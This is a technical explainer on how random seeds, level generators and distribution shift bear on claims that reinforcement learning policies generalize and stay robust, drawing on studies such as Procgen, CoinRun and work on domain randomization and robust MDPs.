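# Random seeds and distribution shift in tests of robust reinforcement learning policies

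## What do "random seed" and "distribution shift" mean in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment such as a game, a road network or a simulated robot. At each step, the agent observes the environment, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is now usually a neural network whose weights the training process adjusts. An episode is one attempt, from a starting state until the robot falls, the game ends or time runs out. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, though many papers give later rewards slightly less weight. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high average return.

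Most training happens in a simulator, a program that computes what the environment would do next, because trial and error takes many trials. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, simulated 1.2 billion time steps to train a walking policy for a four-legged robot. The robot makes a hundred decisions a second, so this equals about 139 days of continuous walking.

Besides the reward, which measures success, safety research uses a second number called the cost, which measures harm such as a collision, a fall, or a joint pushed past its range. A cost limit is the largest expected cost per episode that the designer will accept.

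### The three jobs of a random seed

A random seed is the integer that starts the fixed calculation a computer uses to produce random numbers. The same seed in the same program always gives the same sequence. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) repeated a training run with its original seed and got a network identical to the last bit. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) point out in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* that a simulator is a deterministic program and all its noise enters through the seed.

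An experiment needs random numbers in at least three places, and papers use the one word "seed" for all of them.

| | What it fixes | What a new value gives | For a walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed | The random choices of one training run, such as initial weights and exploration | A different policy | A second controller, trained from scratch by the same recipe |
| Episode seed | The chance events of one test episode | Another attempt by the same policy | A start with the body turned a little to the left |
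| Level seed | The layout that a generator builds | Another layout of the same kind | Another stretch of bumpy ground |

"We tested on new seeds" can therefore describe three different experiments. Ten new training seeds produce ten policies, and the spread among them shows how much training results depend on chance, though the environment may be the same for all ten. Ten new episode seeds give one policy ten attempts. Ten new level seeds give one policy ten layouts, which are new to it only if the experimenter kept those seeds out of training.

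Papers use "seed" in different ways, so the method section needs checking each time. Zhang and colleagues use "training seeds" to mean the seeds that fix the starting states an agent trains on, so their condition with 100 training seeds does not involve 100 trained policies; they averaged over five runs. In *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026), each seed controls the initial weights, the sampling of training data and the randomness of the evaluation, so a difference between two seeds could come from any of these. *TANDEM* (2026), on training several agents together, separates these roles. It trains on roughly 12,000 generated worlds, reports scores from 100 other worlds, and uses a single separate seed, 42, for weights and action sampling in every method. That design could accurately be described as having 100 seeds or one. Each method has one trained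 policy, and the paper reports its comparisons as conditional on that one draw.

Reveron-Fonseca also uses separate seeds, in a small grid world, but divides the randomness among them slightly differently. The map seed sets both the walls and the agent's starting position, while another seed controls only the actions sampled from the trained policy. What the level seed and the episode seed each control depends on the simulator's code.

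*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains why it helps to give each random component its own seed, using the example of two neural networks of different sizes. Both runs start from global seed 0. The larger network uses more random numbers to set its initial weights, so the environment then draws different numbers in the two runs, and the agents face different events despite sharing a seed. With separate generators for the network and the environment, they would face the same events. The driving simulator *Driver Dojo* (2022) also divides the environment's own randomness, with separate seeds for the street map and the traffic.

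### Context

A layout and a friction coefficient are both set when an episode begins, stay fixed until it ends, and may be different in the next one. Anything that behaves this way is called context. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) lists gravity, the length of a robot's limbs, the weight of its payload, the placement of walls and the lighting as examples. In medicine, the context can be a patient, since two patients may respond differently to the same treatment.

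The standard model of a single environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. A contextual MDP is a family of MDPs, one for each context *c*, together with a distribution *p(c)* over contexts. The MDPs share the same states and actions, but their transition rules, rewards and starting-state distributions may depend on *c*. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use this model in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to organise the literature on policies that are used in new environments without further training.

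Under their definition, a level seed is a context. In Procgen, a suite of video games with generated levels, this seed completely determines the level. They do not count the seed behind chance events within an episode as a context because, they argue, nobody can choose it outside a simulator. An episode seed therefore selects one outcome within a context. A training seed is not part of the environment.

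Requiring the context to stay fixed for a whole episode is a simplification. Biedenkapp gives the example of a robot that steps off a paved path onto grass to let a pedestrian pass. Kumar and colleagues included such changes in their simulator, which redraws friction, payload and other parameters during an episode. The probability of a redraw is 0.004 per step in training and 0.01 in testing, or about four redraws per full-length episode in training and ten in testing. The model can still cover such changes if the context is defined as their entire schedule.

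Write J(π, c) for the expected return of policy π in context *c*, averaged over starting states and chance events. The expected return over a distribution of contexts *p* is then

J(π, p) = E<sub>c∼p</sub>[ J(π, c) ],

that is, the average of J(π, c) when *c* comes from *p*. Suppose a robot earns 100 on dry ground and 20 on wet ground. If 95% of episodes are dry, J is 96. If half are dry, J is 60, and the policy has not changed at all. The same formula works for cost, with harm in place of reward.

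### When the distribution changes

Let p_train be the distribution of contexts in training and p_test the distribution in testing or deployment. Distribution shift means that p_test ≠ p_train. The wet ground example above is a distribution shift, even though the robot had trained on both surfaces and only their proportions changed.

Authors disagree on whether to call such a case out-of-distribution (OOD). *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) applies the term whenever the two distributions differ. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) works with a narrower setting, in which the two distributions have different supports (the sets of contexts that can occur). The broader usage includes cases where a rare condition becomes common, which can matter as much for safety as an entirely new one.

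In the formula, p_train has to mean the distribution that the training contexts were drawn from, not the particular contexts drawn. For example, the usual Procgen protocol trains on 200 levels and tests on the full range of levels. Kirk and colleagues class this as a same-distribution test because the 200 levels are a random sample from the full range. If p_train covered only those 200 levels, every test on a new level would count as a shift. A policy can still do worse on a held-out level, one that the same generator made but training did not use. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a limited number of training environments typically produces an overfitted policy even when they come from the test distribution, so a drop in score on new levels does not prove a shift.

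A robot might learn to walk on ground from a terrain generator, with friction between 0.4 and 2.0. *ODYSSEY* (2025), a system for four-legged robots, uses this friction range and also varies the starting position and joint angles from episode to episode.

- A new starting pose, from the same range of poses as in training. The context is the same as before, and only the chance events differ.
- A new terrain from the same generator. The context is new, but its distribution is the old one.
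- A floor with friction 0.35. No training episode could have produced it, so p_test differs from p_train.

The first two tests can be hard, and a robot may well fall in them. (Setting the robot down on its back would put it outside the range of poses, so that would no longer be the first test.) But only the third test changes the distribution, and no episode seed or level seed will produce a floor at 0.35.

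Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, define shift without contexts. They compare the joint distribution of one step of interaction (state, observation, action, next state and reward) before and after a possible shift, and require that at least one of the mechanisms that generate these has changed. If obstacles move one cell per step by a fixed rule, the scene looks different at every moment, but there is no shift until the rule changes. The definition includes changes that a list of contexts can easily miss, such as running the same network at lower numerical precision. It excludes a common use of "distribution shift" in work on learning from recorded data, where the phrase often means that the new policy reaches situations the recordings barely cover while the environment stays the same.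 Like the context-based definition, it does not count a new seed as a shift if the generator is unchanged, because the seed alters no mechanism.

### Domain randomization and the moving boundary

"Out-of-distribution" describes a test in relation to a declared training distribution, and the term has no definite meaning without that declaration. For example, friction of 0.35 is out-of-distribution for a robot trained on 0.4 to 2.0, but it is within the static friction training range of 0.3 to 1.6 given in the *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026). Friction of 1.8 is within the first range and outside the second. (Two simulators may treat the coefficient differently, but that doesn't change how the values compare with the ranges.) *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025), which covers racing vehicles that the policy has not met before, explicitly separates the training contexts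 from a held-out set labeled OOD.

Both friction ranges are examples of domain randomization, or training across deliberately varied simulator settings. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes the usual form, in which the simulator draws new settings at the start of each episode. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) presented an early version of the idea in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, for a network that locates objects in camera images. They argued that with enough variety in simulation, the real world may amount to one more variation for the model. In the formal version of this hypothesis, given in *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021), the real world's parameters have a probability above zero under the randomized distribution.

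An engineer can therefore turn an OOD test into an in-distribution test by changing only the training range. If the engineer lowers the bottom of that range from 0.4 to 0.3 and retrains the robot, the test floor at 0.35 falls within the training distribution. This is sensible if real floors are slippery. The score at 0.35 will probably improve, but it now supports a weaker claim, that the robot copes with a kind of floor it has practised on.

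Widening the range of training conditions works only for parameters that the simulator can vary. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, observe that simulators expose a finite set of parameters and that contact softness, for example, often cannot change during training. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained a walking policy only on rigid ground, then took the robot through snow and mud, which no range of friction values can reproduce.

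A shifted test is not always far from the training conditions. Kumar and colleagues trained with friction from 0.05 to 4.5 and tested with friction from 0.04 to 6.0. If the test values are drawn evenly from that range, about three quarters of them fall inside the training range. But the ranges of five other parameters also widen, and if all six are drawn evenly and independently, only about one test draw in ten has all six values inside their training ranges.

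### Three claims that need different evidence

"Robust" can mean at least three things. The first is that an algorithm trains reliably, so running it again with a different training seed produces a comparably good policy. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measure this as variability across training runs, separately from variability across repeated trials of one fixed policy. Variability across training runs matters to anyone who will repeat the training, but a robot's owner has only one policy, and the average across runs may describe it poorly.

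The second claim is that this one policy can handle new episodes and held-out levels, as long as they are drawn from p_train. Evidence for it comes from running the policy on many episodes and levels with its weights fixed. Handling training seeds carefully does not provide this evidence. *Let's Play Again* (2019) makes this point about agents for Atari video games. Researchers can use confidence intervals to judge how many runs or episodes are enough.

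The third claim is that this policy stays safe when conditions change. Supporting it requires a named p_test that differs from p_train, and a cost with a limit, because a policy can earn a high return and still occasionally fall badly. Wibowo and colleagues ask authors to state which components they altered and by how much, and to limit the claim to those changes. For example, testing a robot on slippery floors doesn't show whether it is safe with a heavier load.

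None of the three claims implies another. An algorithm may produce a good walker on every run, yet all of those walkers may fall at 0.35. One lucky run may also produce a policy that stays upright at 0.35 when nine others from the same algorithm fall. A single table can provide evidence for all three claims but support some much better than others. Kumar and colleagues average their simulation scores over three randomly initialized policies with 1,000 episodes each, all under the wider test ranges. Their scores therefore cover many episodes, but only one particular shift and three training runs.

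## Does success on new seeds or unseen levels show generalization?

Reinforcement learning researchers have long tested policies by default in the same environment they used for training. For example, an agent practises an Atari game and is then scored on that game. Without added randomness, an Atari game responds to a given sequence of button presses the same way every time, so a program can search for one good sequence and replay it without looking at the screen. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) cites a program of this kind, called Brute, which beat the best learning method of its day on 45 of 55 Atari games.

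Researchers responded by adding noise to the test. With random starts, the agent takes over after some idle steps, or from the middle of a recorded human game. With sticky actions, the environment sometimes repeats the previous action instead of executing the one the agent chose, for example with probability 0.25. Either kind of noise can make a memorized sequence of button presses fail, but both only test the policy on new episode seeds in a context it was trained on.

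### Memorizing with a neural network

A neural network that uses the screen image can also memorize its training levels, which is harder to detect. Training makes an action more likely if it earned reward on those levels. If the levels are ten mazes, "turn left at this junction" earns as much as "head for the reward", so nothing in the training data favours the rule that would also work in an eleventh maze.

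Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues tested this in grid mazes where the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. A level seed determined each maze, the best possible score was always 2.1, and the test mazes came from separate seeds. In a second version, the level seed randomly made each object in a training maze good or bad, with equal probability. No rule about the objects carries over between these mazes, so an agent can only get a near-perfect training score by memorizing them.

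| Training mazes | Ordinary rewards: training mazes | Ordinary rewards: new mazes | Coin-toss rewards: training mazes | Coin-toss rewards: new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With ordinary rewards, every row has a perfect training score, so that score gives no hint of which agents will fail in new mazes. With coin-toss rewards, the agents still came close to the maximum on 1,000 mazes. (Each figure is an average over the three agents with the highest training reward, so the table doesn't show how a typical run turns out.)

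The researchers then retested agents trained without noise in their own training mazes, adding sticky actions, random starts or both. The scores stayed high, even for agents that did badly in new mazes. Changing the amount of stickiness hardly helped distinguish an agent trained on 10 mazes from one trained on 10,000. A sticky action moves the agent only slightly off its usual path, and a network that reads the screen can usually find its way back. Testing with noise therefore detects a program like Brute, but not a network that has memorized the maze along with the region around its route.

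Zhang, Ballas and Pineau tested how many starting states an agent must train on to cope with new ones. In some of the tasks, the seed that fixes the starting state also places the goal, so it acts partly as a level seed. Each test used 100 new seeds. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, training on about ten seeds was enough. In Thrower, where a simulated arm throws a ball into a box, the average test score rose from −101 with one training seed to −53 with five, but only to −50 with 100. When the researchers put five boxes in random places and told the agent which one counted, it overfitted even with 100 training seeds. The number of training seeds needed therefore depends on how much of the task each seed changes.

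### Three ways to split generated levels

A level generator makes it easy to set up a separate test on held-out levels. If a seed is the only input to the generator, Kirk and colleagues observe, the experimenter's one meaningful choice is how many levels to train on. They describe three protocols:

- Train on a single level and test on the full range of levels.
- Train on a small set of levels, small enough to memorize, and test on the full range.
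- Train on the full range except for a few held-out levels, and test on those.

Kirk and colleagues found no purely generated benchmark that used a single training level, and suggested that the difficulty puts people off. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) describes one such experiment, in which each agent trained on one level of Minigrid, a family of small grid worlds, and was then tested on 1,000 new levels. The researchers wanted to predict generalization from a network's weights, so they needed a wide spread of scores, including zeros.

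The small training set is the usual choice in research on generalization, including work with Procgen.

Holding out a few levels from the full range is common in benchmarks with other aims, such as MiniHack, which builds its tasks from the dungeon game NetHack. Kirk and colleagues judge that this protocol tests little beyond whether the agent has memorized its training levels. An agent that gets a new level in nearly every training episode gains nothing by memorizing any of them, so its score on a few more new levels should be about the same as its training score. They still want the protocol to be the default throughout reinforcement learning, including work that isn't about generalization, because it matches more real uses than testing in the training environment does. A delivery robot, for example, will rarely cross exactly the ground it trained on. This seems right as a minimum standard,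 because the test takes little effort and failing it reveals a serious problem, though passing is weak evidence of anything more.

### How the gap closes

The generalization gap compares the two scores. If a policy π trained on levels *c*<sub>1</sub>, …, *c*<sub>n</sub> from a distribution *p*, its gap is

G(π) = (1/n) [ J(π, *c*<sub>1</sub>) + … + J(π, *c*<sub>n</sub>) ] − J(π, *p*),

that is, its average return on the training levels minus its expected return over all levels. Both terms refer to the same generator, so a large gap is a sign of overfitting and not of distribution shift.

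Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the gap in CoinRun, a platform game they designed for the purpose. The character starts at the far left of the level and has to reach a coin at the far right, past obstacles that kill it. The coin is the only reward, so the score is in effect the percentage of levels solved. Agents trained for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply. The researchers ran the whole experiment five times and drew new training levels each time, so the averages do not depend on one lucky set of levels. They estimated each agent's score from 10,000 episodes. These are the results for IMPALA, the deeper of the two image-processing networks they compared:

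| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

The training score barely changes, while the score on new levels rises by more than 30 points. As the training set grows, agents gain less from tricks that work on one level and more from rules that work on all of them. The agents in the last row trained on levels drawn from the full range. They saw about two million of the roughly four billion possible levels, and the gap between their scores on training levels and new levels is zero to within the noise.

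The number of training levels needed varies a lot from game to game. In a maze game from the same paper, the agent sees only the cells around it. After training on 1,000 mazes, it scored 92 on those mazes and 68 on new ones, and the gap did not fully close until it trained on about 128,000 mazes.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues also tried to reduce overfitting in agents trained on a fixed set of 500 levels. Adding randomness during training worked best. Overriding some of the agent's actions and rewarding the policy for keeping its choices varied each improved scores on new levels more than standard methods such as weight penalties and data augmentation did. In the mazes of Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, sticky actions and random starts during training helped only a little. Noise can therefore reduce overfitting in some games, even though it was a poor way of detecting it in the mazes.

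CoinRun later became one of the 16 games in Procgen. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents for each game on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. The agents strongly overfitted to small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. For routine use, they recommend 500 training levels at the hard setting or 200 at the easy one. They chose 500 because it is near the point where generalization begins, so the standard test deliberately leaves room for overfitting.

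They also imitated the old Atari set-up by starting every episode on the same first level and moving the agent through a fixed sequence as it finished each one. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the levels, although a learning curve from the fixed sequence alone would have looked like steady progress. They concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

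### When a small gap means little

A policy that acts at random has a generalization gap of about zero because it does equally badly on training and test levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues report that some of the gaps in their results are small only because the agents did poorly on both.

The gap between training and test performance can be misleading even when the agents are good. On CoinRun, the smaller of the two networks had a gap of 1.7 points after training on 16,000 levels, and IMPALA had a gap of 1.8 points after training on 4,000. But the smaller network failed on 12% of new levels, three times IMPALA's 4%, and that difference matters much more than the gap to anyone affected by the failures.

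*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compares scores on eight Procgen games with those of a player that picks every action at random. The study was small, with six training runs per game in its main experiment, split between two network designs. The runs lasted 8 million steps instead of the 25 million that are standard for the easy setting, so the policies are weaker than usual, which makes them good examples of what a generalization gap can leave out.

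In CoinRun, which scores 0 or 10 in this version, the gap was 0.02. The policies averaged 5.72 on new levels, and random play averaged 3.28. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues had found that a policy could score about 5 with the screen blanked out, so these policies had learned little from what they saw, despite the near-zero gap. In StarPilot, a shooting game, the policies scored 18 on new levels after 8 million steps, with a gap indistinguishable from zero. Longer runs, which also used more parallel copies of the game, produced better policies with a larger gap, scoring about 28 on new levels with a gap of 2.1.

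In Heist, by contrast, where the player collects keys to reach a gem in a maze, policies scored 6.94 on their training levels after 25 million steps, about twice the score of random play. On new levels they scored 3.00, compared with 3.15 for random play. The longer training substantially improved play on the 200 training levels but had no measurable benefit on new ones. One of the two network designs had a significantly smaller gap between training and new-level scores, which would normally count in its favour, but neither design did clearly better than random play on new levels.

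The gap also depends on how the tester chooses actions from the probabilities the policy assigns to them. The tester can either draw an action from those probabilities or always take the most likely one. Keshari tried both with the same trained networks on Miner, a digging game. Drawing actions gave a score of 5.93 on new levels and a gap of 1.55. Taking the most likely action gave a smaller gap, 0.61, but the score fell to 0.60, below the 1.17 of random play. This may be because a policy that always makes the same choice can get stuck repeating a mistake, while a random player eventually tries something else.

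Published Procgen code often relies on a default to decide whether to draw actions at random during testing. Keshari examined twelve codebases and found eleven that test on held-out levels. All eleven draw actions at random for the type of agent in question, and nine do so without an explicit setting at the point of testing. Six of the eleven report a running average collected during training. That average can help compare training algorithms, but it mixes several versions of the policy, so it does not describe any single version that someone might deploy.

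Kirk and colleagues still see a use for the gap. If one algorithm scores higher on new levels but another has a smaller gap, a cautious user might choose the second, because its training score better predicts how it will perform in use. They advise ranking algorithms by test performance first and reporting the gap alongside it. Adding Keshari's comparison with random play takes minutes. For a safety claim, the failure rate on new levels is the most useful figure, and the gap mainly helps to explain that rate.

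### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Procgen scores are usually normalized so that 0 is roughly what a policy achieves without seeing the screen and 1 is close to the best possible score. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists a mean score of 0.33 on unseen levels for PPO, the standard baseline algorithm, after training on 200 easy levels. This is not the best reported result, but it shows that a common algorithm still scores far below the maximum on the standard test.

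Part of the shortfall may come from what the agents can see. Procgen normally shows them 64-by-64-pixel images, which can make it hard to tell which way a small fish or spaceship is facing. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) built Procgen-HD, which draws the same levels at other resolutions. They compared IMPALA with a modified design that averages image features across the whole screen. The modified network performed 28% better when each used its best settings. The test protocol is a good example of current practice, with five training runs per game, 2,500 test episodes on freshly drawn levels, and bootstrap intervals.

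Policies that learn by imitation can also overfit to 200 training levels. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) compares two policies trained on demonstrations from Heist and a maze game. One copied ordinary experts, and the other copied experts from whom some of the task information was hidden. Both policies approached the maximum score on the 200 training levels. On unseen levels, the policy that copied ordinary experts got slightly worse as training went on, while the other kept improving.

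Testing agents on their training levels used to be the default, and it still happens. The main Procgen results in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) are scores on the 200 levels that the agents trained on. This is a reasonable way to compare how well two algorithms learn a fixed task, and the paper's tables clearly label the levels as training levels. But a reader who knows Procgen as a generalization benchmark could easily mistake these for scores on unseen levels.

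### What a level seed cannot isolate

Generated levels have two advantages over levels made by hand. First, they offer more variety. An earlier benchmark used levels from the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, but according to Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, there were so few that agents struggled to generalize and progress was hard to measure. Second, nobody picks the test levels. A random sample from the generator gives an unbiased estimate of J(π, *p*), and a researcher cannot quietly leave out the levels that make a method look bad.

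Testing on unseen levels covers only the variation that the level generator can produce. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which success on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator had made the training levels. Their own game, CoinRun, provides a simpler example. The coin is always at the far right, so even a score of 98% on unseen levels cannot show whether a policy has learned to reach the coin or just to run right. Distinguishing the two requires a variant of the game with the coin somewhere else, which no level seed produces.

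Kirk and colleagues object that a seed gives the experimenter no control over what changes. Levels from neighbouring seeds may differ in layout, colours and number of enemies at once. If a policy fails on a fifth of new levels, the experimenter cannot tell from the seeds whether moving enemies, wide gaps or an unfamiliar background caused the failures. Someone would have to label the levels afterwards or examine how the generator works. Random seeds also test rare hazards poorly. If a generator makes a certain trap once in a thousand levels, a test of 2,500 episodes will include it two or three times on average, which is too few to learn much about how the policy handles it.

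One proposed solution is to combine generated factors with ones the researcher controls. Obstacle Tower, a 3D climbing game, generates the layout of each floor but lets the researcher set the visual style. MiniHack lets the researcher specify as much of a level as they like and generates the rest. Procgen-HD is a modest case, in which the researcher controls image resolution and everything else about the levels stays the same.

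Combining controlled factors with generated levels brings back some of the hand-picking that generated levels were meant to avoid, since someone has to choose which factors to control and what values to test. But others can inspect those choices, and the generator still supplies new levels for every value. For the walking robot, an experimenter could lower the friction from 0.4 to 0.35 while still drawing new stretches of bumpy ground from the same generator. If the robot then fell more often than it did on a large sample of that terrain at 0.4, the lower friction would be the likely cause.

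## How are policies tested on changed dynamics, and what do the tests find?

An environment's dynamics, also called its transition rule, depend on values such as floor friction, gravity, body mass, motor strength and the delay before an action takes effect. A tester can set these values directly, which a level seed does not allow, but then has to decide how the test values should relate to the training values.

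### Interpolation, recombination and extrapolation

Kirk and colleagues explain the options with a policy trained under varying friction and gravity. In each training episode, one of the two lies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. On a graph of friction against gravity, the training contexts form two lines that meet at a corner.

| Kind of test | Examples (friction, gravity) | Relation to training |
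|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | (0.5, 1) and (1, 1) | The values and their combination both fall within the training contexts |
| Recombination | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) | Training covered each value, but never the two together |
| Extrapolation | (0.2, 0.5) and (1.1, 1.5) | At least one value lies outside its training range |

(Kirk and colleagues call recombination "combinatorial interpolation" and also define it by the convex hull, the region enclosed by straight lines between training contexts. Both of their example points lie outside that region, so the definition in the table follows the examples.)

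Recombination is easy to overlook. A paper might list friction from 0.5 to 1 and gravity from 0.5 to 1. If training never varied the two together, most of that square is out-of-distribution, though a reader would assume that training covered all of it. Recombined settings can also be physically harder than those in training. A walking robot's maximum acceleration on level ground before its feet slip is proportional to friction times gravity. That product never falls below 0.5 in training, but it is 0.25 when both are 0.5, so the robot has half the grip of its worst training episode even though training included each value separately.

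Kirk and colleagues expect a test to be harder when more factors fall outside their training ranges, and easier when those ranges were wide. They see no reason to expect a standard method to behave correctly at entirely unseen values, and think extrapolation will need something extra, such as prior knowledge or adaptation during the test. In experiments, the effects of extrapolation range from a slight drop in performance to near-total failure.

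### Plain and specialized methods

In 2018, papers on this subject each used their own tasks and protocol. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) put several methods through the same tests, using three versions of each of six simulated control tasks. The fixed version always uses the default physics. The random version draws new parameters for every episode from a range around the defaults, and the extreme version draws every parameter from just outside that range. For a one-legged hopping robot, friction is 0.8 in the fixed version and between 0.5 and 1.1 in the random version. In the extreme version, friction is between 0.2 and 0.5 or between 1.1 and 1.4, and motor power and body density are also outside their random ranges.

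The researchers compared two algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two specialized schemes built on top of them. EPOpt collects a batch of episodes and trains only on the worst tenth. RL² gives the network a memory of its recent actions and rewards so it can infer the current physics and adapt. Each policy trained for 15,000 episodes and was tested on 1,000, and the researchers repeated the whole procedure five times. They tuned each algorithm only on the version of the environment it trained on, so the shifted tests had no influence on the settings.

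They measured the share of episodes in which the policy reached a goal, such as walking 20 metres. This suits changed dynamics better than return does, because a heavier robot uses more energy and so earns less reward even if it walks just as far. These are average success rates over the six tasks, in percent, for whichever of two network designs extrapolated better (RL² used only one):

| Algorithm | Fixed to fixed | Random to random (interpolation) | Extrapolation |
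|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 10 | 21 | 5 |
| RL² with A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| RL² with PPO | 22 | 30 | 21 |

Packer and colleagues concluded that the plain algorithms generalized better overall than the specialized ones. The exception was EPOpt with PPO, which improved on plain PPO in all three columns, although it did better only on the three tasks with continuous actions and worse on the other three.

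The result is weaker evidence against specialized methods than it looks. Most of them failed to learn even the fixed task reliably, so their low extrapolation scores mainly reflect how hard they were to train. The extrapolation score is also the geometric mean of the scores on three tests: fixed to random, fixed to extreme, and random to extreme. In the first two, the policy trained on a single setting, so EPOpt had no difficult physics to concentrate on and RL² had nothing to adapt to.

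Success rates also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, A2C scored 100% at interpolation and 94% at extrapolation. On the hopping robot, PPO succeeded in 86% of episodes in the fixed version, 40% at interpolation and 10% at extrapolation. The researchers had chosen the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on fixed physics would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. A drop was therefore expected, and its size depends on the ranges they chose.

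### Ranking algorithms by their training scores

In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) tested whether high training scores go along with robustness. If they did, researchers could keep ranking algorithms by training score and skip the shifted tests. The study used five simulated control tasks, with 12 training seeds for each method and 20 test episodes per condition. The researchers added noise to observations, actions or the physics at every step, or changed mass, friction, gravity and wind for a whole episode. For each kind of disturbance, they increased the strength in steps and summed the returns into one robustness score.

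Zhao and colleagues then compared seven variants of PPO, some with smaller networks or an added incentive to keep actions varied. Across the variants, training return and robustness score were negatively correlated in 18 of 20 combinations of task and disturbance. For changes that lasted a whole episode, the correlation was between −0.42 and −0.63 on four tasks and +0.32 on the fifth. They warn that choosing an algorithm by its training return will often select the least robust one.

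With seven variants, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Three of the 20 correlations meet that threshold, and all three involve noise in observations or actions. The study therefore doesn't establish that better training scores make policies less robust to changed physics. It does show that a training score is a poor substitute for testing under shifted conditions, since even a correlation near zero would make the score useless for picking the robust variant.

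Training under varied conditions gave mixed results in the same study. On a two-legged walker, PPO trained with moderate action noise scored 1,952 under noise twice as strong, while PPO trained without noise scored 920. Training with varied mass, friction, gravity and wind made almost no difference on the walker. When those factors varied twice as much in the test as in the varied training, the score was 2,468 with that training and 2,462 without it. Averaged over all five tasks, varied training did help.

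### Optimizing for the worst case

Many specialized methods aim to improve the worst case. Let P be a transition rule, 𝒫 a set of transition rules chosen in advance, and J(π; P) the expected return of policy π in an environment that follows P. The robust MDP objective is

max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>P∈𝒫</sub> J(π; P),

that is, to find the policy whose lowest expected return anywhere in the set is as high as possible. Researchers call 𝒫 the uncertainty set.

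Domain randomization usually maximizes the average return over a set of dynamics, while the robust objective maximizes the worst-case return, so the two can lead to different policies. Suppose one policy earns 100 on dry ground and 20 on wet ground, and another earns 55 on both. If half the training episodes are wet, the first policy averages 60 and is better under domain randomization. The second is better under the robust objective because its worst case is 55 rather than 20.

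If *v* is a policy's lowest expected return over 𝒫, then J(π; P) ≥ *v* for every P in 𝒫. The average return over any mixture of those rules is also at least *v*, so the guarantee holds even if wet ground goes from rare to common. But it covers only 𝒫, which the engineer chooses, just as they choose the ranges for domain randomization. If 𝒫 contains friction values from 0.4 to 2.0, the return at 0.35 could be below *v*.

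The guarantee also concerns return, so a safety claim needs a separate condition that expected cost stays under its limit for every P in the set. The guarantee applies to the true minimum, but neural network training only approximates this minimum, often by training an adversary to find harmful settings. Testers then estimate *v* from a finite number of trials.

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRLS* that some algorithms assume an adversary that can pick new physics at every step, after seeing the agent's action. The formula above instead has one fixed P. The two versions have the same solution if the adversary can choose separately for each state and action, but it cannot do so when one friction coefficient applies to the whole floor. An algorithm built for the step-by-step adversary may therefore find a policy that is not the best for fixed but unknown friction.

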